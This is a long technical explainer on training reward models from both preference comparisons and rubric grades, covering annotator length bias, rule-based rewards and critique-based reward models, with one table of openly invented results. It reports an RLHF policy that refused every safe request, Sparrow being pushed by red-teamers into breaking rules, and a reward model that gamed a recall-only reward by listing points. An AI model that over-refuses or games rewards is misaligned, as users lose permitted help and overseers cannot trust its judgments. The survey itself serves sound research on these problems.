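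In the medicines project, the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and an LLM judge checks them against the accuracy criterion alone. The developer keeps pairs of answers where one passes, the other fails, and their lengths are within 10% of each other. Annotators then compare the two answers in each pair under the new instruction. When lengths match, the length terms in the Bradley–Terry formula cancel, so the reward model learns about accuracy from these pairs but not about length.

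Pairs of answers with similar lengths don't undo a preference for length that the reward model has already learned from older data. To reduce the weight on length, the developer also needs some pairs in which the accurate answer is shorter. A dataset containing only such pairs could teach the model to favour short answers instead.

To check the instruction, the developer sets aside 400 new pairs, and a pharmacist confirms which answers are accurate. Two annotators compare each pair, one with the old instruction and one with the new. At the median speed of JudgmentBench's lawyers, this takes about 26 hours. With 100 pairs of each type, the invented results are:

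| Type of pair | Correct choice | Old instruction | New instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer longer | Accurate answer | 88% | 90% |
| Lengths matched | Accurate answer | 73% | 85% |
| Accurate answer shorter | Accurate answer | 42% | 71% |
| Both accurate | Clearer answer | 78% | 71% |

Each change has a margin of error of roughly 9 to 13 points, well below the 29-point improvement on pairs with a shorter accurate answer. By the same calculation as before, the weight on accuracy rises from 0.83 to 1.55 and the weight on length falls from 1.16 to 0.65. Length still has some influence, so the matched pairs remain useful.

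When both answers are accurate, annotators choose the clearer one less often under the new instruction. The seven-point drop could be due to chance, or annotators may be paying less attention to clarity because they are looking for errors. The developer should test more pairs of this kind before using the new instruction for the whole dataset.

### Choosing pairs by their rubric scores

Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, tested pairs chosen by rubric score. Their models answer questions about images. For each image and question, language models write a rubric that separates essential criteria from additional ones and gives each a weight from 1 to 3. The policy writes 32 answers. An AI judge scores every criterion 0, 0.5 or 1 in three separate runs, and the median counts. The system then selects preference pairs by five rules:

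1. The preferred answer gets full credit on the essential criteria, with at most one partial credit.
2. The rejected answer fails at least one essential criterion or gets only partial credit on two.
3. The total scores differ by at least a set margin.
4. Of the pairs that meet these conditions, the system keeps the four with the largest score gaps for each question.
5. No answer appears in more than two pairs.

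Yu and colleagues compared this method with selecting pairs by a coarser outcome signal, such as whether the final answer is correct. On three tests about diagrams, charts and other images, the policy averaged 81.14 before DPO. DPO on the outcome-selected pairs lowered the average to 75.82, while DPO on the rubric-selected pairs raised it to 82.69.

They then changed one part of the method at a time and measured the results on their own, broader benchmark:

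| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 61.01 |
| No separate test of essential criteria | 58.36 |
| No limit on reusing answers | 59.34 |
| Smallest allowed score gaps | 59.96 |
| Randomly chosen score gaps | 60.76 |
| One round of training instead of three | 59.27 |

Before training, the policy scored 59.48 with its usual long answers and 52.36 when told to be concise. The trained versions were also told to be concise. Testing the essential criteria separately made the largest difference, which is consistent with treating hard requirements separately from quality criteria. Choosing the largest score gaps beat choosing random ones by only 0.25 points, which could easily be noise.

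Yu and colleagues trained the policy directly on rubric-selected pairs, so their experiment doesn't show that such pairs improve a reward model. Rubric scores, rather than annotators, determined the preferred answer in each pair. They also looked for pairs with large overall differences, whereas a developer trying to correct a neglected criterion wants answers that differ on that criterion but are otherwise similar. That similarity makes it clearer which difference should matter, but it also makes the score gaps smaller, and pairs with the smallest gaps gave worse results in this experiment. Until someone tests targeted pairs, it would be sensible to add them to an ordinary dataset instead of replacing it.

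### Recovering the criteria that annotators use

Rubrics list the criteria that experts think should matter. Researchers can analyse preference labels to find which criteria seem to have influenced annotators. If a criterion appears in the rubrics but doesn't predict annotators' choices, annotators may be neglecting it. If a feature predicts their choices but appears in no rubric, it may reflect a bias, or a real quality that the rubric writers missed.

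Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reduce a preference dataset to a short list of principles. OpenRubrics writes a rubric to explain each pair, but this method looks for principles that explain many pairs:

1. A language model reads each pair and its label, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The system groups similar principles together.
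3. It keeps one from each group at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the system counts how often the result matches the label.
5. The system discards principles that don't help to predict the labels, or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and ranks the rest.

Some of the resulting principles are unflattering. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, users chose the "overly lengthy" answer 57.1% of the time and the answer with a numbered list 62.3% of the time, counting only the pairs where each principle applied.

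To test whether such principles describe a dataset's preferences, Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in a set of 648 pairs and recovered principles from half of the pairs. On the other half, a language model matched 61% of the reversed labels when given the principles and 34% without them. The principles contain useful information but leave many choices unexplained. The researchers warn that the principles are correlations, and that different lists may fit the same data equally well.

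Movva and colleagues instead convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using only a few of 32 possible features. A language model reads examples of each feature and names it. They then use a regression to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant.

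When used to predict preferences across seven datasets, the features achieved about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. The strongest preference on Arena was against refusals, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs where this feature was strongest, they found refusals of toxic requests losing to answers that often contained unsafe content. Inverse Constitutional AI had missed this pattern.

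This method would probably have missed the accuracy problem in the medicines project. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers from their data, partly because their numerical representation is unlikely to capture correctness. Rubric grades are therefore still needed to check facts, while recovered criteria are more useful for noticing patterns of style, tone and refusal.

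### Relabelling and dropping suspect pairs

Once the developer knows about a bias, they may need to correct labels that annotators have already provided. Movva and colleagues tested this by reversing up to 1,000 Arena labels, starting with the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, and training a reward model on the corrected data. This small number of changes raised accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on other questions showed no clear change.

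The developer needs to relabel by the criterion that annotators neglected, which isn't always the feature that predicts their choices. In the medicines sample, annotators chose the longer answer in 123 of the pairs that differed clearly in both length and accuracy. That answer was inaccurate in only 42 of these pairs, so reversing all 123 labels would correct 42 and make the other 81 wrong.

Another case from Movva and colleagues shows why someone has to read the pairs before reversing the labels. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts, so reversing the labels would have rewarded answers for going off topic.

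For the medicines project, an LLM judge could check the older pairs for accuracy and flag those where the preferred answer fails and the rejected one passes. A person then reviews a random sample of the flagged pairs. If the label is wrong in 80% of the sample, reversing all 1,000 flagged labels would leave about 200 errors instead of 800. If it is wrong in only half, reversing them gains nothing, and it's better to drop the pairs or have people review them all. *RLTHF* also combines automatic reversal with human review.

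### Recording strength and a reason

Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair of answers. Annotators could call either answer slightly better, better or much better than the other, or mark both as invalid, and they gave a reason in 10 to 50 words. The researchers removed any pair that at least one annotator had marked as invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three judgments that agreed most closely. They dropped the pair if those three were more than two steps apart, and otherwise used their average as the label.

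This filter suits general-purpose data, but in a hybrid design it could remove the most important judgments. Suppose three annotators prefer a long answer by 2, 2 and 3 points, and a fourth strongly prefers the other answer because the long one contains a wrong dose. The filter would discard the fourth judgment as an outlier. A developer who can have some pairs graded with a rubric should send this one for grading instead, along with pairs that an annotator marks as invalid.

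Wang and colleagues also excluded requests for medical, legal and financial advice, so their method is a better guide to collecting routine preferences than to handling critical examples.

Recording preference strength takes little extra time. Wang and colleagues trained their reward models with a version of the Bradley–Terry penalty that accounts for strength, which an earlier study had found to work better than the standard one. However, annotators may use the scale differently. In this dataset, annotators from one company mostly chose "better", while those from another more often chose "slightly better". The researchers suggest the difference could come from the companies' training or from easier prompts. A developer should compare annotators on some of the same pairs before treating their strength ratings as equivalent.

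Annotators' written reasons can show why they neglected a criterion. If they chose an inaccurate answer because it was "more thorough", they may not have noticed the error, and a checklist could help. If they noticed the error but called it minor, the instructions need to explain why such errors matter. In Wang and colleagues' data, 49.4% of reasons contained words associated with correctness (62.4% for science questions) and 31.2% words associated with length. These are minimum estimates, because a keyword search misses reasons that use other words.

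*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* proposes asking people which example and which features they prefer, then using their answers to expand the preference data. For instance, someone who prefers a mushroom for its colour and shape may not care about its weight. In the medicines project, an annotator could tick "wrong dose" instead of writing a sentence. This would cost less but limit annotators to reasons the developer had already thought of, so the list should include "other" with space to write.

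### Does a checklist narrow attention?

A checklist may make annotators focus on the listed faults and overlook unlisted qualities that comparisons can capture. The comparison labels would then measure the same things as the rubric grades, and would cost less but be less reliable.

Some evidence supports this concern. Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed slightly less with human preferences when it followed recovered principles than when it was simply asked to choose the better answer. They suggest that it focused on the short list of principles and lost a more nuanced understanding of what people prefer. People may respond differently from GPT-4o.

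Wang and colleagues' code data raises a similar problem. The researchers told annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. On a code test where only correctness mattered, a reward model trained only on the code pairs picked the better answer 54.8% of the time, while one trained on science pairs did so 66.7% of the time. The researchers suspect that the guidelines contributed to the lower score, though the two sets of pairs also differed in other ways.

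A list of features is also likely to miss some of the annotators' reasons. Movva and colleagues compared their features with people's written explanations, and about 40% of the explanations matched none of the features active in the pair being explained. Some explanations were too brief or unclear to match anything, but others may have described qualities that the method had not found.

At least for questions about medicines, ignoring a known accuracy problem would be worse than giving somewhat less attention to other qualities. The developer can limit this effect by restricting the checklist to serious faults and leaving out matters of taste. In Community Alignment, for example, most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A rule in favour of lists would hide that disagreement without improving the answers.

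Annotators could also make an overall choice before they see the checklist, then decide whether to revise that choice. If the developer records both choices, the data will preserve the annotator's first impression and show what the checklist changed. Changes should occur mainly in pairs with a listed fault. If annotators often change their choices on other pairs, the checklist is probably affecting more than it should.

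This method can't show whether annotators who see the checklist many times start looking only for the faults on it. To find out, the developer could give the checklist to a random half of the annotators and add a fault that isn't on it, such as a condescending tone, to some answers. If the annotators with the checklist miss that fault more often than the others, the developer could use the checklist only for prompts where the listed faults are likely and have annotators compare the remaining pairs without it.

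## Training one reward model on both kinds of label

After collecting comparisons for every pair and rubric grades for some, the developer has to train a reward model on both. They can convert the rubric scores into preference pairs, add a loss for rubric errors to the usual preference loss, train on the grades first and the comparisons second, or train separate models and combine their scores.

Training in sequence has some direct support. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found that training on ratings and then on preferences gave a better reward model than training on either alone. However, the gain was less than one point, and the labels were overall ratings, not rubric scores. DeepMind and OpenAI kept safety rules separate from the preference model and added the two scores. With either method, rubric scores and preference scores have different scales, and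 simply mixing them can make the reward model worse.

### Matching the two scales

Comparisons determine only the differences between a reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt. Adding 50 to the score of every answer about warfarin and subtracting 50 from the score of every list of cat names wouldn't change how well the model fits the comparisons. Rubric scores can't shift this way because they always run from 0 to 1.

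Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. That is enough for picking the best of several answers, but when a rubric score is added to a preference score, the size of the differences between scores matters too. They also recommend comparing answers to different prompts, which would link the scores across prompts and leave only a constant added to all of them undetermined.

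The size of a Bradley–Terry difference depends on how consistently people choose. Sun and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that each annotator judges an answer's true value with a personal bias, and that these biases vary in a particular way across annotators. If nearly everyone notices a small fault, the difference is large, even though a rubric might deduct only a few points for it.

The overlap sample lets the developer convert between the scales. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a lease, and the rubric gives 5 points for the notice period, 3 for the rent review and 2 for plain language. Answer A meets the first and last criteria and scores 0.7. Answer B meets the last two and scores 0.5. If people prefer the higher-scored answer in 70% of pairs with a gap of 0.2, the matching reward difference is:

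ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85

One point on the rubric scale then equals about 4.2 points of reward. Without the conversion, a difference of 0.2 would imply that people prefer A only 55% of the time.

If the model scores A 0.8 higher than B, the preference loss is −log sigmoid(0.8) = 0.371 when an annotator chooses A. That loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, so this label alone would keep increasing the difference. When an annotator chooses B, the loss is 1.171 and training reduces the difference. With 70 choices for A and 30 for B, the two effects balance at a difference of 0.85.

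Establishing the conversion requires win rates at more than one score gap. If a multiplier of 4.2 is right at every gap, people should prefer the higher-scored answer in about 60% of pairs with a gap of 0.1 and 89% of those with a gap of 0.5. If the measured rates differ, the developer needs a curve instead of a single multiplier.

The conversion can also bring annotators' biases into the rubric score. In the medicines example from the previous section, annotators chose the accurate answer only 40% of the time when it was the shorter one. Matching the scale to those choices would give accuracy a value of −0.41. For hard requirements, the developer should use choices that an expert has reviewed, or set the size of the penalty directly.

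### Converting rubric scores into pairs

The simplest method treats the answer with the higher rubric score as the winner and trains on the result like any other comparison:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(higher-scored) − r(lower-scored))

This works with any existing preference training code and needs no conversion of scales. It discards the size of the rubric gap, though, unless the developer includes it in the loss. Wang and colleagues tested two ways of including preference strength. Here d is the preferred answer's lead, and m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

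loss with a margin = −log sigmoid(d − m)

scaled loss = −m × log sigmoid(d)

Suppose annotators call one answer much better than another and the model scores it 1 point higher. The ordinary loss is 0.31, the scaled loss is 0.94 and the margin loss is 2.13. The margin loss heavily penalises this correct ranking because it treats "much better" as requiring a lead of 3 points. The scaled loss only gives strong preferences more influence. Reward models trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7 on RewardBench, against 91.5 for both the ordinary and margin losses. A developer could use the rubric gap as m in the scaled loss, although the experiment used only annotators' stated preferences.

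Preference pairs made from ratings worked less well than real comparisons. Wang and colleagues took a reward model that they had trained on ratings, which scored 93.0, and trained it further. Training on pairs made from the same ratings lowered its score slightly to 92.9, while training on real comparisons raised it to 93.7. When used to train a policy with DPO, the converted pairs lowered its length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 38.1 to 32.6, while real comparisons raised it to 40.4.

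One reason may be that ratings hide differences between similar answers. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Rubric scores have more possible values, but they can also tie.

A reward model can also learn the wrong behaviour from converted pairs if they cover only one side of a rule. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case at OpenAI. Annotators used detailed rules to rate answers to safety-related prompts, and the researchers turned those ratings into comparisons. The comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but the policy trained with that reward model refused every safe request in the test.

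The cause was a shortage of comparisons in which refusing was wrong. Only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal among their bad answers, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The researchers corrected this by replacing one weaker answer to each safe prompt with a refusal. A developer who converts rubric grades for the warfarin question into comparisons should likewise include questions about safe drug combinations, with the answer that gives a needless warning marked as the worse one.

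Converting grades to pairs therefore suits a developer who only needs to rank answers and whose graded examples include answers that follow each rule and answers that break it. If the developer needs a pass mark, conversion won't work, because a pair only shows which of two answers is better.

### Adding a rubric loss to the preference loss

Another option is to train on both labels at once:

total loss = preference loss + λ × rubric loss

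A routine example contributes only a preference loss, while a critical example contributes both. The multiplier λ sets how much the rubric matters. With the conversion from the lease example, the rubric loss could be:

(r(A) − r(B) − 4.2 × rubric gap)²

At a reward difference of 0.8, this is only about 0.002. If the developer leaves out the 4.2, it becomes (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36, almost as large as the preference loss. Training then pulls the difference down towards 0.2, although the comparisons support 0.85. The table shows where it settles if annotators choose A 70% of the time:

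| Rubric loss | Final difference | Predicted preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 70% |
| Converted scale, any λ | 0.85 | 70% |
| No conversion, λ = 0.1 | 0.54 | 63% |
| No conversion, λ = 1 | 0.27 | 57% |

Reducing λ limits the damage but also reduces what the model learns from the rubric. The developer should match the scales first, then choose λ by testing several values on examples left out of training.

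This rubric loss depends only on differences, so the model's scores can still shift between prompts. To support a pass mark, the loss has to apply to each answer separately:

(r(A) − 4.2 × rubric score − c)²

The constant c must be the same for every prompt. Using one constant fixes the level of the scores on graded prompts, but the developer still has to test whether that level carries over to ungraded ones.

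*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar combination in Sparrow, DeepMind's experimental dialogue agent, which could search the web and show evidence with its answers. Sparrow's preference model learned mainly from people's choices between answers, but an extra loss trained it to predict whether each answer with evidence was plausible and supported. Raters could also mark every answer in a comparison as poor, and another loss then pushed the scores of those answers below zero. This gave zero a meaning that comparisons alone couldn't provide. The researchers report that the extra losses improved the preference model. The labels used for these losses were simple judgments, not rubric scores.

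A developer can also give the reward model two outputs, one for preferences and one for rubric scores. The outputs share most of the network but have their own scales, so the developer can train on both kinds of label without converting one to the other's scale. The developer still has to match the scales when combining the outputs into one reward.

A summed loss suits a project that needs a single fast score and has enough examples with both kinds of label to match their scales. If the two labels often conflict because annotators neglect a criterion, the model will learn a compromise between right and wrong labels.

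### Ratings first, preferences second

Training in sequence avoids having to choose λ. The first stage trains the model to predict each answer's rating or rubric score s, and the second trains it on comparisons:

first loss = (r(A) − s(A))²

second loss = −m × log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness, and then chose between them. Three to five annotators normally judged each pair. Removing pairs with strong disagreement or no clear winner left 6,766 comparisons for training.

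| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Preferences only, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with ordinary loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with scaled loss | 93.7 |
| Preferences with scaled loss, then helpfulness ratings | 92.2 |

Ratings and preferences worked about equally well alone. Training on both in sequence helped only with the scaled loss, and only when the ratings came first. The researchers attribute the poor result in the reverse order to a mismatch in scale. Preference training can produce scores from about −35 to 5, so a model that is then trained to predict ratings from 0 to 4 starts with very large errors.

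The advantage of 0.7 points over ratings alone is small. The researchers tested several saved versions of each model and reported the one with the best RewardBench score, which inflates the results somewhat. Some prompts also overlapped with RewardBench, and removing them lowered the combined model's score from 93.7 to 93.3. The gain was largest on difficult chat questions, where the score rose from 84.2 to 85.7. The safety score fell from 94.6 to 94.3, so there is little reason to expect this order of training to improve safety judgments.

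The annotators had also written reasons for their choices. Models trained to write such a reason before naming the better answer reached 88.1, compared with 90.0 for a model trained to name the better answer without a reason. The researchers caution that the reasons followed no fixed structure and that a larger or more structured set might do better.

Newer reward models score higher than these. *Support Vector Rubrics* reports an average of about 96.3 over the same four RewardBench categories for a version of Skywork with only 8 billion parameters. Skywork's developers focused on collecting and filtering large amounts of preference data. A developer deciding whether to add ratings should therefore also consider spending the same money on better comparisons.

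In a hybrid design, the first stage would use only the graded examples, perhaps a tenth of the data. Wang and colleagues had both labels for most of their prompts, so their result doesn't show whether such a small first stage would help. It also doesn't show whether the model would retain what it learned from critical examples after training on many more routine ones.

Preference training also removes the meaning of the original scale. After the first stage, a score near 4 meant a perfectly helpful answer and a score near 0 an unhelpful one. The researchers adjusted the model further after the second stage, and the final model's scores ran from about −33.5 to 2.7. An answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. A developer who needs a pass mark should keep a copy of the first-stage model and apply the pass mark to that model's scores.

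Training in sequence suits projects that have many reliable grades and need accurate ranking. It is also easy to try, because each stage uses a standard loss.

### Adding the scores of separate models

A developer can train a separate model on each kind of label and combine their scores afterwards. Sparrow had a rule model alongside its preference model. To train the rule model, Glaese and colleagues asked people to try to make Sparrow break a particular rule, such as one about threats, stereotypes or financial advice, and then say whether it had. The rule model learned from these judgments to estimate the chance that a conversation broke a given rule.

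The preference score had no fixed range, while each rule score was a probability. During policy training, the researchers therefore subtracted a running average from each kind of score and divided it by its running standard deviation before adding them:

total = (preference score − mean)/SD + (average rule score − mean)/SD

They also added small programmed rewards for valid and concise answers. Standardising stops one score from dominating just because its numbers are larger, but it doesn't determine how much a rule violation should matter compared with a less helpful answer.

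Training on the preference score alone made Sparrow's answers more popular but increased rule-breaking. Adding the rule score reduced rule-breaking, and people trying to make the final system break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. But Sparrow did no better than earlier versions on several rules with less training data, including those against medical and legal advice. The researchers also note that many people who supplied preferences had never worked on the rules, so they may have unknowingly preferred answers that broke them.

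To choose among several finished answers, Sparrow multiplied the scores instead:

score = sigmoid(r − average r) × (product of the rule scores)^(1/n)

The first part is the Bradley–Terry probability that the answer beats an average one, which puts the preference score on a scale from 0 to 1. The second part is the geometric mean of the n rule scores, where a high score for a rule means the answer probably follows it.

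Averaging over many rules can hide a serious violation. Suppose an answer scores 0.95 on each of 23 rules, the number Sparrow used in training. If one score falls to 0.05, the geometric mean falls only from 0.95 to 0.84. The answer could make up for this if its preference score rose from 1 point above average to 1.6. The ordinary average used in policy training would fall even less, to 0.91, although standardising could make that drop count for more. Hard requirements therefore need a separate penalty.

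### Fitting the rules to the preference score

Mu and colleagues solved the scale problem at OpenAI by fitting the rule weights to the preference model's scores:

total reward = preference score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

Most of the features φ are a language model's estimates of whether a simple statement about the answer is true, such as "it refuses the request" or "it contains judgmental language". Others are estimates of whether the answer belongs to a broader class, such as ideal or disallowed. The relevant features depend on whether the prompt calls for a firm refusal, a gentle one or full compliance.

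The researchers wrote the rules and labelled 518 answers by hand to improve the grader's instructions. A language model then wrote four answers, designed to differ in known ways, to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the policy should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer containing the forbidden material. The rules determined their correct order, so nobody had to compare them.

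The weights minimise the hinge loss:

loss = max(0, 1 + total(worse) − total(better))

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. In the earlier example of a confident mistake, a preference model gave 3.0 to an answer approving ibuprofen for someone on warfarin and 0.5 to one advising against it. The rules would have to give the safer answer an advantage of 3.5 points, 2.5 to close the gap and 1 for the required lead. Because the loss compares totals for the same prompt, adding the same amount to both preference scores doesn't change it.

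The fit takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each type of request were enough. A developer can therefore refit the weights whenever the preference model changes. In a human evaluation, OpenAI's researchers compared three policies:

| Safety signal in training | No unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
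| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages and is high only when both are high. The rules had the highest F1 score because they avoided most needless refusals. But the policy trained on human comparisons produced less unsafe content, both here and on a separate set of unsafe prompts (99.8% against 96.0% safe). If an unsafe answer is much worse than a needless refusal, F1 is the wrong measure for choosing between the two methods. The human evaluation also included only 70 prompts that warranted a firm refusal.

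The researchers also tried using only the rule score on safety prompts and only the preference score elsewhere:

score = rule score for safety prompts, preference score for all others

This produced slightly more needless refusals than adding the two scores. The preference score was evidently useful on safety prompts, perhaps because it rewarded helpful answers to prompts that were safe to answer. Switching by subject is simpler, since the same model scores every answer to a prompt. It may also be better if the preference model is badly wrong about a subject. Switching based on a judge's uncertainty is harder, because different answers to the same prompt may receive scores on different scales.

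Separate models suit rules that change often, since the developer can revise a rule without collecting new comparisons. The disadvantage is the compute needed to run a grader on each new answer. Mu and colleagues found that their largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly and the next largest only 74.8%, so a smaller grader may not be accurate enough. Sparrow needed less compute because its models shared their first 64 layers and only the last 16 were trained separately.

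The researchers expect rules to be harder to use for tasks such as essay writing, where quality is hard to break down into simple statements. They suggest using rules for definite instructions and preferences for qualities such as overall coherence.

### Learning the weight of each criterion

*Support Vector Rubrics* introduces a way to learn criterion weights from preference data, using a shared bank of criteria. A language model proposes criteria that distinguish the better answer from the worse one in existing preference pairs, and a small network reads each new prompt to choose which criteria apply. The lead of A over B is then:

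F = α₁w₁z₁ + α₂w₂z₂ + … + αₖwₖzₖ

Here α is a criterion's relevance to the prompt and w is its general weight. An LLM judge determines z by deciding which answers pass the criterion. If only A passes, z gains 1, and if only B passes, it loses 1. A bonus of 0.25 goes to whichever answer the judge considers better on that criterion. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, log(1 + e^(−F)), where F is the difference between the scores.

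In the lease example, only A states the notice period, only B states the rent review, and both use plain language. Ignoring relevance and the small bonus, F is w₁ − w₂. If people choose A 70% of the time, the two weights should differ by 0.85. Both answers meet the plain-language criterion, so the comparison gives no information about its weight.

After each round of training, the system finds pairs it still ranks wrongly, or correctly by only a small margin. A language model writes new, plausible but inferior answers to the prompts from those pairs, and the system uses these answers to discover more criteria. This is similar to refining rubrics on the best answers, except the resulting criteria and weights apply to many prompts.

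With six selected criteria per prompt, the method reached 82.8% accuracy on *RubricBench*, close to the 83.1% for human-written rubrics and well above the 59.0% for rubrics that the same judge wrote itself. Giving the six criteria equal weights reduced accuracy to 64.3%. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing importance labels made little difference, but their rubrics were specific to each prompt. Criteria from a shared bank may be only slightly relevant to a particular prompt, and equal weights give those the same influence as the most important ones.

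The learned weights did less well on safety. The method scored 83.8% on *RubricBench*'s safety questions, compared with 92.5% for human-written rubrics. It scored 82.8% on RewardBench's safety questions, compared with 95.7% for Skywork, whose training included dedicated safety data. It is also not yet known whether the criteria would train a better policy. When the judge scored answers separately, as most policy training would require, its accuracy on *RubricBench* was still 79.7%.

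Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, calculate weights without using preferences at all. A language model rates answers from about 70,000 pairs on ten safety rules, and a reward model with one output per rule learns to predict those ratings. The weight of each rule depends on the entropy H of its ratings, a measure of how evenly they spread over the possible values:

weight ∝ e^(−H/2)

For example, a rule whose ratings are spread evenly over five values has an entropy of 1.61. A rule that gives one rating to 90% of answers and another to the rest has an entropy of 0.33 and gets about 1.9 times as much weight. Li and colleagues chose this formula because rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the answer people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93 on the combined data, but it was calculated from only ten rules.

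On RewardBench's safety questions, the entropy weights scored 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a small network that learned the weights. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one group of questions that models should decline to answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. A single-score model trained on preferences from the same starting point reached 82.7% overall.

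A rule can have low entropy without being useful. A rule that gives every answer the same rating has zero entropy and gets the largest possible weight, although it can't distinguish between any two answers. A rule that rarely changes its rating but is usually wrong when it does would also get a large weight, and could do harm. The developer should therefore check each rule's accuracy on expert-reviewed pairs before trusting its entropy.

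Neither method handles hard requirements well. If almost none of the training pairs contain a dangerous drug combination, preferences give little evidence for weighting it heavily, and the entropy of its ratings doesn't measure how much harm it could do. It is safer to set those penalties by hand and learn only the weights of the quality criteria. Mu and colleagues tried hand-set weights at two strengths. The stronger version was about as safe as the policy trained on human comparisons and refused far fewer safe requests, though more than the version with fitted weights.

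## Extending detailed judgments from a small subset to the rest of the data

In the training methods of the previous section, a rubric grade affects the loss only on its own example. A generative reward model writes a critique before each verdict, which lets the developer apply expensive expert feedback more widely. The developer can use expert feedback on some examples to learn what a sound critique contains, then reward sound critiques on examples without such feedback.

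Two systems, RM-NLHF and EnGRICH, extend human critiques from a small subset to the rest of the data. In their developers' own tests, both beat training on verdicts alone, though RM-NLHF's advantage almost disappeared when EnGRICH's developers reproduced the system. Both took their critiques from one general-purpose dataset, so their results don't show whether critiques of critical examples alone would help with routine ones.

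### Correct verdicts with flawed critiques

Developers often train a generative reward model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when it picks the answer that annotators preferred and 0 when it doesn't. A model that guesses still gets the reward half the time. If a model finds the decisive difference in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest, it will be right on 80% of pairs, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will come with a flawed critique. Training reinforces the flawed critiques along with the sound ones.

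Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often models reach the correct verdict with a flawed critique. They used validation pairs from HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA dataset whose annotators gave reasons for their choices. The critique was flawed in 26.10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.62% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44.24% of those from a 7-billion-parameter reward model built on a distilled reasoning model. In one example, a model chose the better of two answers about the French Revolution for its structure and judged both factually correct, but the human annotator had found historical errors in the other answer. This mismatch was very rare in mathematics, where a model can't easily guess the right answer.

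Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each critique with a human one, so a critique that gave a different but valid reason could count as flawed. The share that were actually wrong may therefore be lower than these rates. Gemini also assessed its own critiques.

### Rewarding agreement with a human critique

To reward sound critiques, the researchers needed an automatic way to recognise them. They labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and tested how often different methods gave the same label:

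| Method | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the critique directly | 73.5% | 49.0% | 26.5% |
| Compare all its points with the human critique | 85.7% | 77.6% | 75.5% |
| Compare only the decisive points | 91.8% | 85.7% | 73.5% |

The comparisons use F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision P is the share of the model's points that the human critique also makes, and recall R is the share of the human's points that the model makes:

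F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5 mini and the decisive points, mainly because GPT-5 mini cost $2 per million tokens and Gemini cost $15. GPT-5 mini was right about 42 of the 49 critiques, so its true accuracy could plausibly be from 73% to 93%. All 49 came from HelpSteer3, so its accuracy on other kinds of data is unknown. The researchers also tried rewarding recall alone, but the model learned to list as many points as it could.

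The reward for each critique and verdict is:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but F1 is 0.5 or less
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and F1 is above 0.5

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. A wrong verdict earns nothing because the critique behind it is almost always flawed too.

The instructions tell GPT-5 mini that if the human critique identifies a fatal error, such as a harmful statement, only that error counts as a decisive point. This rule matters for critical examples. In the warfarin question from the first section, answer A advises against ibuprofen and answer B approves it. A critique that doesn't mention B's approval gets no bonus, however well it describes everything else.

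The rule can also penalise a thorough critique. If a critique includes the fatal error and two other decisive points, its recall is 1 but its precision is 1/3, so its F1 is exactly 0.5 and just misses the bonus. For critical examples, it would make more sense to give the bonus to any critique that includes the fatal error and contains no false claims.

### Predicting the reward with MetaRM

Most preference datasets have no human critiques. RM-NLHF therefore trains a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward without one:

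1. The generative reward model writes eight critiques with verdicts for each pair that has a human critique.
2. GPT-5 mini compares them with the human critique, and the rule above gives each a reward.
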